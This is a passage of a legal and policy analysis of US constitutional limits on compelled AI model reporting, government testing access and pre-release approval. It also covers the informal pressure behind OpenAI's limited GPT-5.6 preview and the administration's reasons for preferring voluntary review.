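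By the same reasoning, Congress could probably require a developer to report which tests it ran, on which version of the model, and with what results. Requiring the developer to explain whether the model was safe enough to release would be riskier, since that calls for a prediction and a judgement. A demand for data on what other companies do with the model would also be vulnerable to challenge, because it resembles the rule on suppliers' emissions.

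A drafter should also have the reports go to an agency and stay there. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block a California law, challenged by xAI, that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that he treated this as a direct disclosure to the public, not a report to the government. In the Ninth Circuit such disclosures generally face strict scrutiny unless they count as commercial speech, and the judge thought this one probably did. But Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he saw "a distinct possibility" of xAI eventually winning. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeals judges appeared sceptical of the company's case at a hearing on 18 November.

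These precedents are not very secure, because they come from one appeals court and the climate decision was preliminary and divided. Judge Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked the whole emissions law. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he reasoned that company data does not become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful. A developer could make a similar argument about a confidential report, which no customer would see.

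A national-security purpose would make the reporting duty easier to defend. A court would readily accept that the federal government has a compelling interest in knowing whether a model can attack a power grid. But the government's questions would have to serve that interest, which would not justify a survey about political bias.

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would do little to limit compelled submission. Under *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), an agency may demand business records if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A corporation also can't withhold records by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination, which only individuals have.

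### Giving access for testing

Officials who run their own prompts on a company's unreleased model are probably searching the company's property. (Buying access to a model already on sale is different, because the Supreme Court has held that an undercover officer who buys something on display in a shop does not conduct a search.) The Fourth Amendment therefore gives the developer its best objection to compulsory access, although Congress can draft the statute to meet most of that objection.

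The Court generally requires a warrant to inspect business premises. It applied that rule to workplace-safety inspectors in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), but let them obtain a warrant without evidence of a violation if they showed that they had chosen the business under a neutral plan. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners know to expect inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards.

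Frontier AI would not qualify as a closely regulated industry today, since no comprehensive federal scheme of licensing or inspection covers it. Congress might be able to change that. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court remarked that if only long-regulated industries qualified, a new and very dangerous industry such as nuclear power never could. Developers would reply that the Court stressed in *Patel* how narrow the exception was. Even for a closely regulated industry, the statute must limit when, where and how officials inspect, so that it partly substitutes for a warrant.

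Congress could avoid this dispute by letting developers have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they face a penalty for refusing it. The Court required that protection in *Patel* for businesses outside the exception. A Los Angeles ordinance had let police demand a hotel's guest records on the spot and arrest an operator who refused. The Court struck it down because the operator had no chance to get such a review first. Review by an administrative judge would have been enough, and the police could have guarded the records in the meantime.

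A statute on models could give a developer five days to contest a test order if the developer preserved the current version and did not release it during that time. The reviewer would need the power to narrow the order, for example by denying the agency a copy of the weights when remote access would be enough to answer its questions.

National security would not excuse Congress from providing this. In *United States v. U.S. District Court* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected the government's claim that national security allowed it to wiretap domestic groups without a warrant. Officials can act at once in an emergency. A model about to take part in an attack might well create one, but routine testing of every new model would not.

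A demand for a version of the model with its safeguards removed would raise the First Amendment issue again. In its 2016 dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone, Apple argued that an order to write the unlocking software would compel speech, because code is speech. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never ruled on the argument. Congress could avoid this issue by requiring developers to submit only versions that already exist.

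### What the government owes for the weights

Keeping a copy of the weights on a government server raises a separate objection under the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on its pesticides to register them for sale. The agency wanted to publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on the law in force when it submitted the data.

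| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency had to keep trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | The agency could use and disclose much of the data | No |

A promise of confidentiality therefore makes it more likely that the government will owe money if it discloses the secret, while a clear warning can remove the claim. But a warning might not protect the government under a compulsory scheme, because the Court relied on Monsanto's choice to submit its later data in return for a valuable registration. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government grants. A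 developer would argue the same about releasing a model, which it can do today without permission. Its claim would be especially strong for a model it had finished before Congress passed the statute, because it had no warning when it spent the money.

Lower courts have differed on how far a law can reduce a company's expectation of secrecy. In 2002 the First Circuit ruled against a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. Oregon's drug-pricing law also lets the state publish trade secrets when that serves the public interest, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's takings claim. PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' association that lost the case, told the Supreme Court that under this ruling its members could never bring such a claim, though it had reason to describe the ruling broadly because it was asking the justices to hear an appeal.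 The property-law blog inversecondemnation points out that Oregon had not actually disclosed any trade secrets. A developer whose weights an agency had given to a competitor would have a much stronger case.

The simplest answer is to test the model on the developer's own servers and make no copy. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by making farms admit union organisers, but said ordinary health and safety inspections are generally not takings. A short, supervised test looks like such an inspection. If the agency does need a copy, the statute should restrict its use to testing, keep it away from competitors and require officials to delete it afterwards. If the military kept the copy for its own use, the government would probably owe compensation.

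National security would not excuse the government from paying compensation. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government compensate a company whose mine it had seized to prevent a wartime strike. But a developer can usually obtain only money, not a court order stopping the government. The Court refused to block the EPA's disclosures, for example, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards.

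Developers might not receive compensation for the loss they fear most, which is foreign hackers stealing their weights from an agency. A court would probably treat the theft as an accident rather than a taking, so Congress would have to provide for compensation in the statute.

### Requiring approval before release

If a model or its output is speech, a rule against releasing it without approval is a prior restraint, which forbids expression in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional, and this is the most serious objection to any of the three rules.

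The presumption does not rule out every licensing scheme. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore exhibitor had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the scheme lacked three safeguards:

1. The censor must have the burden of proving that the law does not protect the film.
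2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue a licence or go to court to stop the showing.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The *Bernstein* panel faulted the encryption rules on similar grounds. The rules set no firm deadline for a final decision, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not provide for judicial review.

Congress could build these safeguards into a statute on models. For example, the statute could give an agency 30 days to test a model, after which the developer could release it unless the agency had asked a court for an order blocking release. The agency would have to prove the danger in court, and the judge would have to rule by a deadline. Congress could not safely copy ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review.

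The government might not need all of these safeguards if its rule had nothing to do with the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court excused a permit scheme for large events in parks from the *Freedman* procedure, though the scheme still needed clear standards and access to the courts. A test of whether a model can break into a practice network is arguably also unrelated to content, because it measures what the model can do. The argument is much less convincing if officials refuse a licence because the model explains how to make a pathogen, because they would be objecting to the information itself.

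Mark and Scher expect an approval scheme to raise both problems and think it might have to survive strict scrutiny. They suggest basing the tests on the risk thresholds that developers have already published for themselves, which would help the government show that it had targeted specific dangers.

National security arguments help the government here, but less than one might expect. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed an order blocking publication only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government's best-known success is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after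 a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

Mark and Scher look for support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher compare this training to the open release of a dangerous model, which terrorists could also use. The comparison has a serious weakness, because the Court emphasised that the ban covered help coordinated with those groups and left independent speech alone. A developer that publishes weights for everyone looks more like an independent speaker.

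*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is probably a better precedent for the government. The Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of TikTok burdened speech, but upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. Congress had worried about China's access to Americans' data, which was unrelated to what people said on the app, and the Court deferred to Congress's judgement about the threat. Congress could similarly justify a licensing statute by citing a model's hacking ability. Barthold thinks the ruling was a mistake, and the Court itself stressed that its ruling was narrow.

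The result may also depend on how the developer distributes the model. If it offers only remote access, the developer can argue that the government does not need to approve a release in advance, because officials can order the model withdrawn if something goes wrong. A developer that publishes the weights cannot make that argument, but publishing them also looks most like what Bernstein wanted to do with his program. Cases about open releases are hard to predict because the government's need and the developer's free-speech claim are both strongest there.

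### When the government's reasons are classified

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. Mark and Scher advise Congress to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Otherwise the government and a developer could dispute whether a developer that has finished training but has no licence yet is entitled to a hearing.

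If a compulsory scheme used the classified threshold from Executive Order 14409, developers would not be allowed to read the rule they had to follow. A court would probably not let the government punish a developer for failing to submit a covered frontier model unless officials had first told the developer that its model was covered. Notifying developers individually would solve this problem without revealing the threshold.

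It is harder to decide how much of the evidence a developer may see. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but had no right to the classified evidence. In a 2012 case about a charity accused of supporting terrorism, the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury should have considered ways to reduce the unfairness of secret evidence, such as an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance. It still found the error harmless, as the D.C. Circuit did in September with Anthropic's due process claim.

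A licensing statute could require an unclassified summary whenever the agency refuses approval, and let cleared lawyers see the rest. Such disclosure would be particularly useful for a cyber test, because the developer's engineers might notice that the testers had set up the model wrongly or misread its output. In an emergency the government could probably act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed immediate orders to stop dangerous mining, but the mine operators were entitled to a prompt hearing.

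## When does a voluntary request become compulsion?

The government may not need a licensing statute if developers do what it asks. In June 2026, OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly. At the government's request, it first released the model to only about 20 organisations, and everyone else waited 13 days. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it faced strong political and commercial pressure. The public evidence is inconclusive on whether officials also made an unlawful threat.

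### What officials asked OpenAI to do

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI began working with officials on the release before Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, so the order against Anthropic did not start those talks. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

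Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department had issued the order against Anthropic, discussed the model with Sam Altman on Wednesday 24 June. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. In The Information's harsher account, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release when Lutnick called and warned it not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* draws on the same report but describes a warning about releasing the model to the public. None of these accounts describes what Lutnick said would happen if OpenAI ignored him.

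OpenAI announced the preview two days later in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "at their request", meaning the government's. The company objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", saying that it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The announcement mentions the June executive order, but no statute or penalty appears there or in the press accounts.

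It is less clear whether the government approved each customer. In a memo reported by The Information, Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The public announcement refers only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said it sent names to officials, who gave feedback. The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman had less reason to be diplomatic with his own staff. But nobody has reported whether officials turned anyone down, so their approval may have been a formality.

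The preview resembled the trusted-partner stage in the June order. But the order has no step in which officials ask a company to delay its public launch, and agencies had not yet written the framework.

During the preview, CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios reported, citing a source familiar with the situation, that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". However, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also said it received a green light.

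When the public launch followed on 9 July, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He didn't say what the changes were, so outsiders can't tell whether officials asked for stronger safeguards or for something OpenAI would not have chosen itself.

### Is this licensing by another name?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the administration's requests already amount to compulsion. Its August paper, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do. In its view, the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it, and developers go along because they saw Commerce force Anthropic's models off the market, which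 works as an "implicit threat" to every later model.

The think tank opposes much of what Trump does, but people closer to him have reached a similar view. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, argued that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos. HSF Kramer, a law firm writing for businesses, thinks the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of the voluntary programme.

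The best evidence for this argument is that Anthropic refused the administration twice, over its Pentagon contract and over taking its models down, and received a formal order soon after each refusal. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it risked a formal order too if it refused.

The White House says a developer faces no penalty for refusing. That is true of the June order, but the Center for American Progress worries about what officials might do under other laws.

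OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful. It had shared models with government testers by agreement since 2024, and in April Anthropic had chosen on its own to give Mythos to selected partners first. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was phasing the release partly because benchmarks could not capture every way people might use GPT-5.6. It also wanted to find out whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, and its human testers still had two weeks of attacks to run on the model.

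The request seems to have changed OpenAI's decision, although all this might have led a cautious company to choose a preview anyway. Altman posted on launch day that the preview was "bad news" and had replaced the open-access launch OpenAI was planning. The company may still have found some use for the extra time.

The government also treated two models with similar cyber capabilities differently. On 22 June OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, while Anthropic was still barred from providing Mythos to any foreigner. The update scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Officials may have worried less about the update because OpenAI presented it as part of its work with security companies and researchers,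 but if they were licensing models by capability, they should have restricted it too.

"De facto licensing" fairly describes how officials handled GPT-5.6, but it is less convincing as a description of a whole system and can mislead people about the law. Selling a product without a required licence is illegal, whereas OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any published order. The government would then have needed a legal power to stop it, and it is doubtful that export-control law would have provided one.

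### Persuasion and coercion

Officials may generally ask a company to do things they could not order it to do. But the First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech, even if they never issue a formal order.

The rule comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unfit for young people. It could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it recommended prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One distributor withdrew the books. The Supreme Court held that the commission had set up a system of informal censorship, rejecting the state's argument that the distributor had been free to ignore the notices.

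In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the rule again. Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which can investigate and penalise insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she had offered to go easy on Lloyd's of London over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices let the case proceed, without finding that Vullo had made a threat. As The Regulatory Review points out, the Court assumed at that early stage that the NRA's allegations were true, and the NRA would still have to prove them.

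Several appeals courts use four factors to separate persuasion from coercion, and the Supreme Court worked through them in *Vullo*. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists them as word choice and tone, the existence of regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive, and judges have to consider the facts together. According to The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech*, the appeals court in *Vullo* erred by assessing each allegation in isolation.

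Most of what is public about the tone of the GPT-5.6 talks helps the government. OpenAI called the government's approach a request, and Altman called the talks collaborative. The main evidence against it is Lutnick's reported warning about sign-off, which sounds more like an instruction. But that report relies on unnamed sources, and Axios reported a milder version of his concern.

OpenAI's case is much stronger on regulatory authority. Lutnick had power over the company, and he had used that power against its closest competitor less than two weeks before he spoke to Altman. OpenAI could not have tested that power in court before its launch date. The two White House offices had no power over OpenAI, but the commission in *Bantam Books* had no regulatory power either.

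It is unclear whether OpenAI perceived a threat. The distributor in *Bantam Books* testified that he had complied to avoid possible court action, but OpenAI has given no such explanation. It wrote that the preview was the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it expected a worse result if it refused, though not necessarily a penalty. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, a WIRED report, says that working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary" now, but that is a journalist's judgement. Altman has since said that he thinks government testing is good if it is fair and quick, though a company that needs the government's goodwill would probably say that whether or not it felt threatened.

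OpenAI has the least evidence on adverse consequences, the factor that the appeals court in *Vullo* thought was perhaps the most important, according to Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship*. Nobody has reported that an official mentioned export controls, contracts or an investigation to OpenAI. A threat can be implied, and a judge could find that Lutnick didn't need to mention an order that had been widely reported. But the NRA alleged a specific bargain, whereas OpenAI would be relying mainly on what the government had done to somebody else.

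Proving a threat would not be enough for OpenAI, because the test in *Vullo* concerns threats officials make to punish or suppress speech. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech. It would also have to show that officials objected to what the model might communicate, even though their stated concern was hacking. The claim would be far stronger if officials had demanded changes to the model's political answers, so the details of the undisclosed "many changes" could matter a good deal.

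### What kind of pressure was it?

On the public evidence, OpenAI would probably lose a coercion claim, but a little more evidence would be enough to change that. If Lutnick told Altman that GPT-5.6 would get the same treatment as Fable 5, OpenAI would have the threat it needs for its claim, and the remaining dispute would mainly be about speech.

Commercial pressure explains much of OpenAI's delay, even without any such conversation. If OpenAI had launched on schedule and then received a letter like Anthropic's, it would have had to switch off a product that customers had started to rely on. A short delay before launch was an easy way to avoid that risk, and OpenAI could have worked this out just by reading the news. A court will not treat a company's fear as a government threat unless officials did something to connect the two.

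The political pressure is better documented, since two White House offices and a cabinet secretary took part in deciding how OpenAI would launch a product. But OpenAI also had some political room to resist. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that by late June David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, was warning that restricting access to the best American models departed from Trump's own strategy.

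### Why a court may never decide

OpenAI is the natural plaintiff, because officials dealt with it directly, but it had little reason to sue. A lawsuit would have antagonised the people it was negotiating with and would probably have outlasted the delay. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may get faster results by negotiating, as Anthropic did over the June order, instead of going to court. Anthropic did sue over the supply-chain designation, but that was a formal order that threatened lasting damage to its business. An informal request is also harder to challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally allows a lawsuit only over a final action with legal consequences.

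Customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 might be more willing to sue, but under *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) they would struggle to show standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake for a court to hear the case. Two states and five social media users had complained that federal officials pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing because they had not shown a "concrete link" between the officials' actions and the removal of their own posts (Howe, *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*). The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and often used their own judgement. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that the ruling made "backdoor censorship" much harder to challenge.

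Suppose a small security firm had wanted GPT-5.6 on 26 June and could not get it. The government would argue, as it did about the platforms in *Murthy*, that OpenAI made its own decision, and would quote the company's reasons for a phased release. The firm could answer with Altman's post about the open launch he had planned, which is better evidence of cause than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* had. It might have standing to sue over the 13-day delay. But to get an order against future requests, it would have to show that officials were likely to hold up another model it wanted, because the Court in *Murthy* treated past injuries as relevant to such an order only so far as they helped predict future ones.

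Secrecy would make all of this harder to prove. The plaintiff would need to know who asked for what, but the conversations were private. The framework that officials completed in August is also private, so even a developer's customers cannot check whether a later request followed the government's own procedure. A plaintiff can usually demand documents only after filing a complaint detailed enough to survive a motion to dismiss, and it may need those documents to write such a complaint.

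The restrictions also end before a judge can rule on them. GPT-5.6 was in limited preview for 13 days, and the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but they make an exception if the dispute was too short to litigate and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect the same treatment again. OpenAI could fairly argue for that exception, because Altman expects to go through the process again with the company's next model. But he also told CNBC that it would go "much smoother" next time, and if he is right, OpenAI will have even less reason to sue.

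## Why has the government relied on voluntary review?

President Trump chose voluntary review mainly because he and some of his closest advisers did not want standing regulation that might slow American developers. The record of decisions supports this explanation best. Without a statute, a compulsory scheme would have been at serious risk in court, but little in the public accounts suggests that this decided the matter. Speed, the government's need for technical help and the developers' own interests explain why a voluntary programme was workable better than they explain why officials preferred one.

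### How 90 days became 30

Officials may have considered something stronger than voluntary review in spring 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made review mandatory, and Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* describes an original version that compelled companies to share their models. Neither article identifies its source, and the draft does not appear to be public. There is firmer evidence that some officials were thinking along these lines. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, they publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale, which is a form of preclearance.

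By May the plan was voluntary, and Trump was due to sign it on Thursday 21 May. The leaked text, published in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, gave the government up to 90 days with a covered frontier model before other trusted partners received it. It already disclaimed licensing and preclearance in the same words as the order Trump later signed. Some companies wanted a window of about 14 days, according to unnamed sources (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*). But days before the planned signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 like-minded figures urged him to require testing (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

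The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump said publicly that the order "gets in the way" of America's lead over China and could have been a "blocker". Most other details come from unnamed sources. Three of them told the Washington Post that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had warned Trump about the order, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*. Earlier that week, Sacks had told officials that he could accept the draft, though he wanted a shorter window. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks began raising objections late on Wednesday, then phoned Trump on Thursday morning without telling even his own staff, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

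Musk's role is less certain. He wrote on X that he spoke to Trump only after the decision and did not know what the order contained, according to Enikos' *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of the Post's report. One of the Post's sources said Trump's calls with Musk and Zuckerberg took place on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had told reporters that morning that he was not signing. Politico also reported a more mundane explanation, that the top chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

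Trump signed the order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls it nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change was to shorten the window from 90 days to 30. A smaller change added the Commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult; the draft had named only the head of NIST. Sacks and several companies had wanted a shorter window, and according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, press reports treated the cut as critical to easing the industry's doubts. None of these accounts identifies who chose 30 days.

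### Was the law the obstacle?

Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have used this order to impose a licensing scheme, because it invokes no statute, and that the courts would have stopped him immediately. NPR's report, carried by Prairie Public as *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, also says that any regulation would have to come from Congress. Both are broadly right about preclearance, but that doesn't show that Trump chose voluntary review for legal reasons. In the reported arguments over the May draft, Sacks and the officials disagreed about delay, China and what a later president might do. No account mentions anyone objecting that a mandatory version would be illegal. If the early mandatory draft existed, someone in the government had been prepared to try mandatory review.

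The administration was also willing to take legal risks. It did so in June, when Commerce relied on a disputed reading of export-control law against Anthropic. And Trump's order did not use legally safer powers. For example, the Defense Production Act would probably have supported a duty to report existing test results, but the order does not impose one. If the government had wanted to compel review and only the law had held it back, it would probably have imposed at least that duty.

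Clear legal authority would eliminate this reason for relying on voluntary review. On the evidence, it probably would not have changed what Trump signed, but it could matter a great deal to a president who wanted compulsory review.

Sacks warned Trump that a future administration could turn a lightly run review system into a weapon. Officials answered that the order would not bind a future administration. That is true, but it only partly meets his concern, because a later president who wanted compulsory review would find it easier to build on a working programme, with trained staff and companies used to taking part, than to start from nothing.

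### Competition with China

This reason has the best evidence of the five, because Trump gave it himself when he cancelled the signing. The purpose section of the signed order also attributes America's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". One source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Trump "just hates regulation". The law firm Jones Walker identifies the underlying assumption that governing AI becomes a competitive disadvantage if it slows American developers relative to their rivals.

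According to Mint, some officials also argued that without a structured review process, China could use newly released models to attack American infrastructure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that took the risks seriously and wanted the order signed. NPR traces the administration's change of course to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, which alarmed officials who had mostly wanted to leave the industry alone. The 30-day window looks like a compromise between the two camps.

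Trump and his advisers seem to have opposed a fixed rule for every new model rather than interference in general, and they kept the freedom to act against a particular one. Jones Walker notes that on 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and in June it forced two models offline. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote in May that voluntary review was "the ceiling" of the administration's policy, but Commerce went well beyond that less than three weeks later.

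This reason would still apply if Congress clearly authorized the president to license models. A president could decline to use that authority, and Trump's statements suggest that he would. Only a statute that required agencies to act would override his objection.

### Speed and technical help

Agreements are quicker to make than rules. Agencies finished the voluntary framework in about two months, while BIS's proposed reporting rule was still unfinished after four months, when Trump revoked the order it was based on. New models also come out quickly. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models.

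Even an agency with clear authority would usually have to take public comments before issuing a rule, so speed would remain a reason to prefer agreements over rules. But speed is a much weaker reason to avoid compulsion altogether. Commerce's letter to Anthropic took effect the evening it arrived, faster than anyone could negotiate a testing agreement.

The evidence that the government depends on developers for expertise is mostly indirect. Trump's order directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, which suggests that officials thought they needed more help from both. Frazier and Rozenshtein call it an open question whether CAISI could review every model that might be waiting in a 90-day window. If all six models in Chilson's figure were covered and every developer allowed the full period, testers would have about six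 models on hand at any time with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window. With the shorter window, they would still have the same number of models to test overall, but a third of the time for each.

There is even less evidence that officials chose a voluntary system because they depend on developers' computing power. When officials test a model by remote access, it runs on the developer's servers, and CAISI's small budget would cover little testing if the centre had to run frontier models itself. Such dependence is therefore plausible, but no account of the drafting gives it as a reason for the choice.

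Even if the law were clear, the government would still depend on developers' help, but review would not have to be voluntary for that reason. Congress could require a developer to supply engineers and computing time along with the model. Officials might still get better results from a willing company, because a reluctant one could answer every question truthfully without volunteering other useful information.

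### Why developers cooperated

OpenAI and Anthropic both discussed the order with the White House before the cancelled signing. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported it, according to Politico, and Sam Altman briefly endorsed the final version on X. Frazier and Rozenshtein give one commercial reason to want some kind of review. Large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may hesitate to use a new model if they can't tell what risks it brings.

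In Just Security's less flattering explanation, the leading developers have invested billions of dollars in AI and want the government to protect them from anything that might weaken their position. Under the order, they help write the rules and choose the trusted partners, while smaller companies struggle to catch up. The law firm A&O Shearman was soon advising companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for trusted-partner status. This shows that companies saw an advantage in taking part, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic supported the order because they wanted to keep competitors out.

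Not every developer saw the same advantage. Zuckerberg reportedly argued against the May draft, and the White House was still asking Meta to sign a testing agreement in late June.

Many of these incentives would remain under a clear statute. OpenAI told Politico that it would press for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, so it was evidently willing to be tested even without the freedom to refuse. But a government that could compel review would not need the incentives, so they do more to explain why voluntary review has lasted than why Trump chose it. Companies may also have cooperated partly because they feared what officials could do under other laws, as the limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests.

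### The September accord

On 29 September the administration made another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies hire their own reviewers. Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). He had also reportedly helped persuade Trump to drop government review in May.

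Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. The signatories promised to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do, create teams to run those controls, work with outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

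The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates. The companies are to form their teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the independent committee meet by then too. The published terms include no consequence for missing either date.

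Officials also circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it stalled, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its tasks include recommending how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to AI failures, according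 to the conservative outlet Townhall (*President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026).

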